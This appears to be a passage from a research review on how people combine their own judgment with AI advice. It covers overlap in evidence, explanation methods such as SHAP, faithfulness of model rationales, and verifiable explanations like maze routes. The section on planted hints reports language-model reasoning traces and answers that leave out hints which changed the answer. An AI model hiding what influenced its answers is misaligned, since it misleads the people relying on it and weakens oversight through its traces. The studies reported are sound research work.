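In this case, if a person ignores the overlap, the AI reduces their accuracy only when the overlap is above 90%. Below that, the new evidence improves accuracy more than double-counting reduces it.

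A weaker AI can do harm at lower levels of overlap, and a stronger one may do better alone than with the person. Amin and colleagues find three patterns as the AI becomes more precise:

- **Low overlap, below 50%.** Even a weak AI helps. At 30% overlap, the person and AI together outperform either alone until the AI's precision reaches about 9.3, more than twice the person's. Beyond that point, the AI does better alone.
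- **Medium overlap, from 50% to 90% in this example.** A weak AI makes the person worse. At 70% overlap, the AI starts to help when its precision passes 2, and does better alone once it passes about 4.8.
- **High overlap, above 90% in this example.** The person and AI together are never the best option. The person should decide alone while they are more precise than the AI, and the AI should decide alone once it is more precise than they are.

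The upper boundary depends on the person's precision and the starting precision, so it is not always 90%. An ideal reasoner working with the AI would never do worse than either the reasoner or the AI alone. In the model, both kinds of failure come entirely from how people combine the evidence.

A more capable AI may not reduce the overlap. Amin and colleagues show that if an AI improves by drawing more findings at random from the same pool, it picks up familiar and unfamiliar findings in roughly constant proportions. The overlap changes if the AI gains access to a new kind of data, or if people start paying attention to different things.

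### Whether people double-count in practice

The same group tested a version of the model on real decisions in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). They used data from ChatBench, an online experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants first answered alone and stated their confidence. They then saw a response from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, two models now several generations old, and gave a final answer. The analysis covered 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 people.

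Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with AI assistance. People using GPT-4o reached 85.1%, but GPT-4o alone would have reached 88.4%. People using Llama reached 79.5%, which was not significantly different from Llama's own 78.7%.

Double-counting does not seem to have been the main problem. Kong and colleagues estimate that people gave the AI's evidence only 0.285 of the weight an ideal reasoner would have (95% interval 0.246 to 0.322). Their model predicts that, at that level of trust, even people who completely ignored the overlap would be worse off with an AI only if the overlap exceeded about 86%. They estimate the actual overlap at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. A second method gave 48% and 37%, still well below 86%.

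The data also do not fit a model in which people ignore the overlap completely. It is unclear how much they allowed for it, because one method suggests that they perceived about a third of the overlap and the other suggests that they perceived all of it. The overlap was small, so there was little double-counting to detect. It was highest in mathematics, at about 20%, and close to zero in moral reasoning. The overlap might be far larger when a radiologist and an AI read the same scan.

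Kong and colleagues then simulated what would have happened if people had trusted the AI more appropriately. Where a person and the AI disagreed, a statistical rule chose the answer more likely to be right, based on the person's confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on that question. The rule raised accuracy by 2.6 points with GPT-4o but lowered it by 1.4 points with Llama. Kong and colleagues suggest that people had an advantage over the rule because they could read Llama's answer and judge its reasoning. If so, the text contained useful information that a probability alone did not, but the experiment did not test this directly.

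In the model, distrust can be useful because giving redundant evidence too little weight reduces the error from counting it twice. Persuading people to trust an AI more could therefore make them less accurate if the AI is weak and mostly repeats what they already know.

Other experiments give mixed evidence on double-counting. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 people photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. An AI then said "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimates. When the AI agreed with a confident estimate, people barely changed it. On average, they stopped responding to an "over 21" recommendation once their own estimate was above about 62%. Someone who treated the AI as an independent source would have kept responding. For example, if the AI were right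 70% of the time, its agreement should have raised a 65% estimate to 81%.

Ignoring agreement is reasonable if the AI is judging the same photograph, since its agreement may add little. But this pattern was an average, and fewer than half of the participants clearly showed it individually. Kovach and colleagues also describe a contrasting study of radiologists by Agarwal and colleagues. In the model that best fitted their judgments, the radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own and also gave the AI too little weight. Correlation neglect may therefore be a greater danger for experts reading scans than for people guessing ages.

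### Showing what the person does not know

If familiar evidence adds little and can mislead, an AI should concentrate on information the person lacks. Amin and colleagues recommend training AI systems to predict what people miss, and suggest designing interfaces that separate new information from what the person already has. An explanation could help make this distinction even without new evidence about the case. For example, a physician who learns that the AI relied on the same shadow she noticed will know not to count the shadow twice. WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a press release about the follow-up study, suggests that when an AI is likely to reinforce a radiologist's mistaken diagnosis, the screen could show how uncertain the AI is and prompt the radiologist to look for other information.

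Designers need to find out what information people miss. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) measure how much an ideal reasoner would gain by adding a piece of information to people's unaided decisions. They tried the measure on four tasks in which 1,088 people had received AI advice. The AI's predictions could add the most when people identified types of art, and those people also improved the most. But the measure only roughly predicted how much people improved. The AI could add less in a task about cities than in one about census data, yet people improved more in the cities task.

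People may also fail to use new information when they get it. In an experiment on deepfakes, or AI-generated videos, Guo, Wu and colleagues calculated that the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information about which videos were fake. People's judgments contained about 15% before they saw the AI's predictions and only about 30% afterward.

For this reason, Guo, Wu and colleagues developed ILIV-SHAP, a version of SHAP that highlights information people are likely to lack. Ordinary SHAP scores how much a feature contributes to the prediction, while ILIV-SHAP scores how much it contributes to the improvement the prediction could make on people's own decisions. For example, if a house's age lowers the AI's price estimate by $11,000 but people already take age into account correctly, age gets a large score in ordinary SHAP and a small one in ILIV-SHAP.

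The researchers tested the method with 421 people who estimated the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa. Each person saw six features of a house, but two of them, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, appeared only as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" with rescaled values, so people could make little use of them. After estimating the prices of 12 houses alone, participants revised their estimates with help from one of two AIs. One used all six features, and the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data so that the two were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%.

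One group of participants saw only the AI's estimate, a second also saw SHAP values, and a third saw SHAP values with highlighting on the features that ILIV-SHAP had identified as adding the most to human judgment. The table shows how much the average error fell after people saw the AI's estimate, in percentage points of the house price.

| AI | No explanation | SHAP | SHAP with ILIV-SHAP highlighting |
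|---|---|---|---|
| Used all six features | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| Used the four understandable features | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

When the AI used all six features, people did significantly better with the highlighting than with SHAP alone (p = 0.002) or no explanation (p = 0.010). SHAP alone did not help. People did better with the six-feature AI than with the other one only when they saw the highlighting, even though the six-feature AI could give them more information.

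With the AI that had less to add, people who saw the highlighting improved least. Their 95% interval (4.80 to 5.83) was entirely below that of people who saw no explanation (5.90 to 6.76). Telling people that information is new to them can therefore help less than giving no explanation when most of it is not new. The highlighting may have led people to give more weight to features they had already considered.

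The highlighting is a garbling because the software calculates it from the house's features and the AI's estimate, so it would not help an ideal reasoner. It helped real people because they did not know what "Feature X" and "Feature Y" meant or how much attention to give them.

Guo, Wu and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept because they created the gap in people's knowledge by disguising two features. In a hospital, nobody would know in advance what the gap was, and the physician might have information that the AI lacked. The hospital would first need to collect physicians' unaided decisions on many cases, along with the correct answers, to find out what they tend to miss.

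## Whether justifications report the real reasoning, and how they change belief

An explanation can cite real evidence about a case and still be wrong about the system it explains. Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan because of the applicant's postcode, but the explanation mentions only her debts. The clerk may find this convincing, since the debts are real, and never learn that the model treats a whole district as a bad risk. The explanation is unfaithful to how the model reached its answer. Whether it also leads the clerk to accept that answer is a separate question that only experiments with people can settle.

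### Why LIME and SHAP only approximate a model

LIME and SHAP have a real connection to the model because both use its outputs on altered inputs. However, Mayne, Kang and colleagues note in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) that both assume each feature independently adds to or subtracts from the result, so they lose information when the effect of one feature depends on another.

A hypothetical model outputs 1 (approve) if an applicant has both a steady job and low debts, and 0 otherwise. Half of all applicants have a steady job, half have low debts, and the two are unrelated, so the model's average output is 0.25. For an approved applicant, SHAP starts from this average and divides the remaining 0.75 equally between the two features, giving each 0.375. If the same applicant had high debts, the output would fall to 0, but a clerk who reads these scores may think it would fall by only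 0.375, leaving the applicant a fair chance. The scores correctly identify both features that matter, but they don't show that approval requires both.

### Whether a language model can explain its own answer

A rationale from a language model has no such calculation behind it. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, points out that when a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the model runs again and produces more text. This second run can use the conversation so far, but it has no record of the internal calculations that led to the first answer. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may improve the answer, but it does not supply that record. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

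Sarkar illustrates the danger with the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that it was and that he could find it in legal databases. The lawyer took this reply as a check on the original citation, although both came from ChatGPT.

Sarkar still thinks such texts are useful. A model's arguments for and against its own answer may help a person think critically, as long as the interface includes a warning that they don't show how the model reached that answer. Someone who has asked for a spreadsheet formula needs to know what the formula does far more than how the model works. People rarely explain their decisions by describing their neurons, and their explanations are often good enough for everyday purposes.

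Sarkar's argument depends on the premise that a model has no access to information about how it reached its answer. This premise may be too strong. The same weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, produce both the answer and the explanation. If they lead a model to treat age as important when it diagnoses heart disease, they may also make it more likely to mention age when it explains the diagnosis. The explanation would then partly reflect how the model reached the diagnosis, even if the model had no record of that process.

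The argument also applies less well to a reasoning trace, which comes before the answer and can influence it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports a test of three models on questions where over 99% of their answers included a particular item. The researchers then inserted text into the traces to steer the models away from that item. DeepSeek-R1 then included it in only 26% or 44% of answers, depending on how extreme the inserted text was, and the Qwen models included it in less than 15%. So the traces did affect the answers, though a trace that affects an answer can still leave out other things that affected it.

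### Tests with planted hints

To check whether a trace mentions what influenced an answer, researchers need to know at least one real influence, so they usually plant one. They give a model a multiple-choice question, then give it the same question with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they assume that the hint caused the switch and check whether the trace mentions the hint.

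In 2025, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues found that traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time, and traces from DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions. A written hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

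The rates depend heavily on how the traces are marked. For the main figures, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each trace relied on the hint. A second method accepted any trace with a telltale phrase, such as a mention of the professor's belief, and passed the rest to a panel of three other language models. This second method gave an overall rate of 82.6%.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
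|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data beside the question gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The phrase search and the judge disagree most about the hint that gives a professor's opinion. Many traces probably mention the opinion and then argue for the answer on other grounds. A phrase search counts this as acknowledgment, but a judge who asks whether the argument relied on the hint may not.

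DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, against 39% in the earlier one. Young suggests that the scores differ because the hints were more explicit, the definition of acknowledgment was broader, and the model may have changed. Model size explained very little of the variation in scores, and two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%. It is therefore hard to predict from these results how faithful another model's traces will be, or even the same model's with different hints.

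People who read only the final answer learn much less. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 10,506 cases where a hint changed the answer. Both the trace and the answer mentioned the hint in 32.4% of cases, only the trace did in 55.4%, and neither did in 11.8%.

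Young interprets this gap as suppression. A simpler explanation for part of it is that final answers tend to be shorter than traces and leave out many other details too. Either way, a person who sees only the answer and a short rationale would usually not learn of the hint.

Traces can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examines solutions in which a model took a clearly illogical step without acknowledging it. When the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet its own solutions in a separate session, it identified an illogical step in all 13 solutions where a person had confirmed one. But it also found fault with 40 of the other 56, so it may simply have been too quick to find errors, and the result doesn't clearly show that it could have flagged the real ones at the time.

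Planted hints are becoming less useful as a test because stronger models are misled by them less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it lacked "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". According to the November 2026 review *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness in different ways, and Google DeepMind's safety reports do not cover it systematically.

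There is also no agreed standard for testing whether a justification reports a model's real reasoning. Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on indirect measures. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these measures rest on different assumptions and that their results vary across tasks and models.

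### Whether explanations help predict a model's answers

Mayne and colleagues developed a test that does not require tricking the model. They reason that a faithful explanation of one answer should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. If a model concludes that a patient has heart disease and gives his age as the main reason, the observer should expect a different answer for a much younger but otherwise identical patient.

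In the test, a model answers a question about one person and explains its answer. The researchers then find a similar record in the same data, one that differs in at most two features. Other language models predict what the first model will say about the second person, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

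score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, for a score of 30%.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, income, employment, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all since superseded. Every model's explanations helped on average, with scores from 11.0% to 36.5%. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they used reasoning traces instead of explanations.

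Nobody could score 100%, because models sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again. Even an observer who knew the answer Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was most likely to give to every question would have scored only 77.8%. The model's explanations scored 35.6%, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the gap between that score and 100%.

Scores also differed widely between topics, with 42.8% for predicting diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of avoiding active intervention. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Across the models for which Mayne and colleagues give figures, between 6% and 15% of explanations misled all five predicting models into getting the next answer wrong.

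Mayne and colleagues also tested whether models have any special knowledge of themselves. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored between 1.7 and 4.3 points higher. If Sarkar is right, there should be no difference, since both texts come from outside the process that produced the answer. Some of the advantage may come from the reasoning trace, which a model can use when it explains itself. But Google's Gemma 3 models, which produce no trace, also had an advantage.

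This is evidence against Sarkar's claim in its absolute form, though the advantage is small, since explanations by other models achieved between 88% and 95% of the score. Most of the predictive value therefore did not require self-knowledge, perhaps because models with similar training weigh the same features similarly.

### Accepting right and wrong answers

A person at work reads one explanation beside one answer and decides whether to believe the answer, without testing whether the explanation reports the real reasoning. Some researchers think this faithfulness matters little as long as she can check the answer. If she cannot, what matters is whether the explanation makes her more likely to accept right answers than wrong ones.

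The early experiments in which explanations seemed to help used AI systems that were much better than people at the task. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online, of whom about 100 completed each version of each task. Some classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right 84% of the time. Others answered 20 LSAT questions with help from an AI that was right 65% of the time. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and some also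 saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually used LIME to highlight the most influential words. For the LSAT, one of the researchers wrote short arguments, including ones for the wrong answers.

On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when the software also highlighted the words behind the recommendation. The difference between 89% and 88% was not significant. On the other tasks too, people with AI help outperformed both the AI and people working alone, and the explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy.

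The totals combined two opposite effects, since explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, because highlighting improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could correctly classify the reviews the AI got wrong on their own, and they learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and began to rely on it less.

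The researchers also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less with uncertain recommendations, but their accuracy did not improve significantly.

These AI systems were small language models that could not write their own arguments. In the LSAT experiment by Cohen and colleagues, a modern model's rationales raised both the agreement rate and the recovery rate, so the older result does not hold everywhere.

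### Arguments for an answer, and arguments on both sides

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could not easily check the AI's answers. They recruited high-school graduates and gave each one eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. DeepSeek-R1 had answered half of them wrongly. Everyone saw the same four problems, plus four chosen at random from a larger set. Participants judged whether each of the AI's answers was correct, earning 25 cents per correct judgment on top of a fixed payment.

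Five groups of 25 people took part. The first saw only the question and the answer. The second also saw DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning trace, and the third saw a summary of the trace, which resembles what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users. The fourth saw a one-sided rationale, and the fifth saw arguments for and against the answer.

Since half the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers that people accepted follows from two figures in the results. Recall is another name for the agreement rate, and precision is the share of accepted answers that were right. When there are equal numbers of right and wrong answers,

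share of wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

When people saw only the answer, recall was 60.9% and precision was 53.3%, so they accepted 0.609 × 0.467 / 0.533 = 53.4% of the wrong answers. The third column below gives the same calculation for the other groups. Palod and colleagues also report these shares directly, and their figures differ from the calculated ones by up to 1.3 percentage points.

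| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.4% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.3% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75.0% | 58.5% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided rationales are "persuasive but not informative", which is stronger than their data support. Compared with people who saw only the answer, people who saw the one-sided rationale accepted 14 percentage points more of the right answers and 5 points more of the wrong ones, so they were better at telling the two apart. People who saw the trace judged as accurately as those who saw arguments on both sides. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which Palod and colleagues call "false trust",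 was highest, at 47.3%, when people saw only the answer. It was 43.9% with the one-sided rationale and 40.9% with arguments on both sides.

The groups are also too small to establish most of these differences. Each group judged about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Chance could easily produce a 13-point gap between two such groups even if every judgment were independent, and they were not, because each person made eight. The rise in right answers accepted, from 61% to 75%, is about that size. The fall in wrong answers accepted, from 53% to 47% with arguments on both sides, is much smaller.

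The value of seeing both sides would also depend on the AI's accuracy. If the AI were right 80% of the time and people still accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, 68% of judgments would be correct with the one-sided rationale and 65% with arguments for and against. Arguments for and against would produce more correct judgments only if the AI were right less than about 61% of the time.

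People's ratings were a poor guide to what they had learned. They said the one-sided rationale helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the trace. But the rationales could not have recorded how the answers were reached, because DeepSeek-R1 produced the answers and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the rationales. People accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but their judgments were correct less often when they found it helpful (55.8% compared with 66.7%).

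Palod and colleagues cite a similar result by Manasi Sharma and colleagues, who found that people who saw only unfaithful explanations trusted the answers as much as people who saw only genuine ones. A reader is unlikely to detect an unfaithful explanation from the text alone.

### Persuasive narratives and medical diagnoses

If explanations mainly work by persuading people, more persuasive wording should strengthen their effect. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Each person read 20 short profiles and judged either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. They were shown GPT-4o's predictions, which were right about 70% of the time. Some saw only the predictions, while others also saw neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanations.

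Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions (p = 0.44). People followed the prediction significantly more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone (p = 0.03). Extremely persuasive wording had less effect, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. It also made them slower to decide. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions, which would explain why following a fairly accurate AI more often did not make people more accurate.

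The people in this experiment saw the same profiles as the AI, so the explanations gave them few new facts. In the exam experiment, a rationale or trace could show readers a solution method they did not know. This may be why explanations seemed to improve judgment only there, although the two experiments also differed in many other ways.

In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues found clear effects in both directions. They asked 257 medical students in China to diagnose 15 cases each by dividing 100 points among five possible diagnoses. The students then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was right in 73% of cases, and could change their allocation. Some saw only the advice, while others also saw reasons for it, such as pain in the lower right abdomen and a raised white-cell count.

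When the AI was right, students put 93.7% of their points on the correct diagnosis with an explanation, up from 87.4% without one. When the AI was wrong, they put 9.4% on the correct diagnosis with an explanation, down from 14.3%. The paper's abstract gives somewhat smaller effects, a gain of 4.3 percentage points and a loss of 4.6.

The loss fell mainly on students who had been right to begin with. Before they saw the AI's wrong advice, these students had put 79.9% of their points on the correct diagnosis. The advice alone reduced this to 35.7%, and the advice with an explanation reduced it to 21.3%. Withholding the explanation would therefore have prevented only a small part of the drop. Students who had started with the wrong diagnosis benefited from explanations when the AI was right. They put 88.4% of their points on the correct diagnosis with an explanation and 74.6% without one.

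### Acceptance, confidence and accuracy

It is well established that explanations can make people accept an AI's answers more often, but less certain how much of the increase consists of wrong answers. The medical experiment provides the strongest evidence that explanations make wrong advice more persuasive, because it combined many decisions with random assignment. Marusich and colleagues' evidence is exploratory, the increase Palod and colleagues found could be due to chance, and the effect was reversed on Bansal's book reviews.

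People's confidence in an answer depends partly on features of the text that have nothing to do with whether the answer is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was correct. In one set of experiments, they varied how certain the text sounded and how long it was. The shortest texts had about nine words and gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". The longest also argued for the answer and typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model.

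Longer texts made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, people would have rated the right one more probable about 54% of the time with the long texts and 57% with the shortest. Guessing would give 50%. Chen, Gao and Liang's experiment found that brief and extensive reasoning raised trust similarly, so the effect of length may level off.

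The language models had useful information that their ordinary explanations did not convey. Given one right and one wrong answer, the probability that a model assigned internally to each could be used to pick out the right one 75% to 78% of the time, compared with about 59% to 60% for people who read the ordinary explanations. Steyvers and colleagues also looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, so that low-confidence answers came with unsure wording. People estimated more accurately how likely the AI was to be right, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most of them lacked the knowledge to find a better answer when they doubted the AI's.

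Liking an explanation doesn't show that it helped. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, gave 136 people answers to reading-comprehension questions, with different kinds of highlighting or written explanation. Half the answers were wrong. No kind of explanation led to significantly better performance than another. People who trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with the explanations tended to perform worse, as one would expect when half the answers are wrong and distrust is useful.

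If an explanation adds g points to accuracy when the AI is right and subtracts h points when it is wrong, it raises overall accuracy only when the AI is right more often than h / (g + h). In the medical experiment, this threshold was 4.9 / (6.3 + 4.9), or about 44%. The AI was right far more often than that, so explanations raised the overall score by about 3 points. Bansal's AI was even more accurate, at 84% on the reviews, but explanations gave no significant benefit. The threshold therefore varies by task, and a designer cannot assume that explanations will help just because the AI is accurate.

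Explanations helped the students in the medical experiment, but not enough to outperform the AI. With explanations, students put an average of about 71% of their points on the correct diagnosis, up from 68% without them. A student who put all 100 points on the AI's diagnosis every time would have averaged 73%.

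## Explanations that let a person check the answer

The medical students could read GPT-4o's reasons for a diagnosis but couldn't use them to check quickly whether the diagnosis was right. Fok and Weld think this is why so many explanations fail to improve decisions. In their theory, an explanation helps to the extent that it lets a person check the answer with less effort than solving the problem would take, a property they call verifiability.

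### Mazes and certificates

Their main example is a maze. An AI answers that a route runs from the entrance to the exit, and a person has to decide whether to believe it. Given only the answer, she must either trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws its route, she can trace the line and see whether it crosses a wall. If it doesn't, she accepts the answer. Otherwise, she searches the maze herself. This way, the two can outperform either one alone, even if the AI makes more mistakes than she does.

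Fok and Weld compare the line to a certificate, which in computer science is evidence that makes the answer to a hard problem quick to check. One such problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. A network of 30 points has 3³⁰ possible colourings, or about 206 trillion, and the search gets exponentially longer as networks grow. But if the network has 60 links, checking a finished colouring takes only 60 comparisons.

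The ideal reasoner of the garbling theorem could work out everything in the line from the maze, but the line spares a real person the search. A sound line proves that a route exists. If the line goes through a wall, there may still be another route, so the person has the whole maze to solve. An AI that answers "no route" can't draw a line to support its answer.

The line also doesn't have to show how the AI found the exit. The check would work just as well if the AI had worked backwards from the exit, or guessed first and searched afterwards. Fok and Weld conclude that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. A complete list of the weights in a large linear model would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to check one prediction. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what an AI can do.

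Two explanations in the same format can differ in how well they let a person check the answer. Suppose an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. The reader can confirm the answer from that sentence. If the AI says that a film review is positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader learns little, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. Spotting a bad reason doesn't help her much either, since the AI's answer may still be right. She may wrongly reject it, and even if she doesn't, she has to judge the review herself.

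Some answers can't be checked in advance. A bank clerk cannot verify that an applicant will repay a loan, because repayment partly depends on things that haven't happened yet. Fok and Weld connect this to research on human groups by Laughlin and Ellis, who found that a group working on mathematical problems needed only one member with the right answer, provided that member could demonstrate it to the others. Matters of judgment, such as lending, may have no answer that anyone can demonstrate.

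Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three exits, where the task is to say which exit is nearest. A line to the recommended exit would not help much, because it would not show how far away the other two are. They conjecture that showing the shortest route to each exit would make the team better than either member alone. The person could then compare the three routes, but would still have to trust the AI that no shorter route to any exit exists.

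### The 29 results

As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. For each one, they record whether the explanation let a person check the answer and whether the team did better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

| Did the explanation enable verification? | Complementary performance | Complementary performance, but also without the explanation | No complementary performance |
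|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 0 | 3 | 21 |

The five clear successes were on mazes, quiz trivia, questions about Wikipedia articles and two sets of multiple-choice questions. In the three results in the middle column, teams also did better than either the person or the AI alone when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing.

The five results labeled as checkable are exactly the five successes. If someone had picked five of the 29 results at random, the chance of picking those five would have been 1 in 118,755. But that figure is meaningful only if Fok and Weld chose the labels without regard to the outcomes, and they don't describe how they chose them. They didn't, for example, ask people who had not seen the results to rate each explanation, or measure how long a check took.

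This hardly matters for most of the list. Eighteen of the results concern feature-importance explanations, and few people would argue that a bar chart of influences lets a judge verify that a defendant will reoffend. The seven results with rationales are more doubtful. Fok and Weld label four of these as checkable, all successes, and three as uncheckable, none of them a clear success. Two of the seven involve similar tasks, multiple-choice questions about long texts. Fok and Weld label the experiment by Parrish and colleagues, in which people read fixed arguments, as uncheckable, and the one by Bowman and colleagues, in which people could question the AI, as checkable. Being able to ask questions may well make an answer easier to check, but this difference is also easy to notice once the results are known.

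### Changing the cost of a check

A better test is to vary how hard the answer is to check and see whether people's decisions change. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) did this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, which reports five experiments with 731 people in total. People had to find the one true exit of a maze among four possible exits. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot tests. Some people saw only the recommendation, while others also saw the AI's route as a highlighted line, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

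The table gives the estimated reduction in over-reliance. The numbers are on the scale of the statistical model rather than in percentage points, and zero means no difference.

| Comparison | Reduction in over-reliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Line instead of answer only, easy mazes (10 × 10) | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Line instead of answer only, medium mazes (25 × 25) | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
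| Line instead of answer only, hard mazes (50 × 50) | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Line instead of written directions, medium mazes | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Line instead of written directions, hard mazes | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent, hard mazes | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

On easy mazes, people could find the exit by eye, so the line saved them almost no effort. On hard mazes, it clearly reduced over-reliance and, in an exploratory analysis, also made people more accurate. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also predicted a reduction in over-reliance on medium mazes, but the data didn't confirm it.

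The comparison with written directions is the most useful for the theory because only the effort differed. The directions ("left, up, right, up") described the same route as the line, but people had to map each word onto the maze. People who read the directions accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no explanation.

In a small exploratory experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues made mistakes even easier to see by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

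Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results by proposing that people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of two options and choose the one that seems worth more to them. People can rely on the AI, which takes no effort but sometimes gives them a wrong answer, or they can engage with the task, either by solving it alone or by checking the AI's work.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a maze takes ten minutes to solve, and the AI is right 80% of the time. Tracing a line takes one minute, and in the 20% of cases where the line is bad, the person then spends ten minutes solving the maze. Checking takes 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 minutes per maze on average and prevents one mistake in every five mazes, so each mistake avoided costs 15 minutes. If the explanation is a list of directions that takes eight minutes to follow, the average rises to 8 + 0.2 × 10 = 10 minutes. That is no better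 than solving every maze alone, and each mistake avoided now costs 50 minutes. In general, a check that takes c minutes saves time over solving alone only if

c < p × s

where p is the AI's accuracy and s is the time needed to solve the problem. Even then, people will check only if a right answer is worth the time. This would explain why a larger bonus made them more careful.

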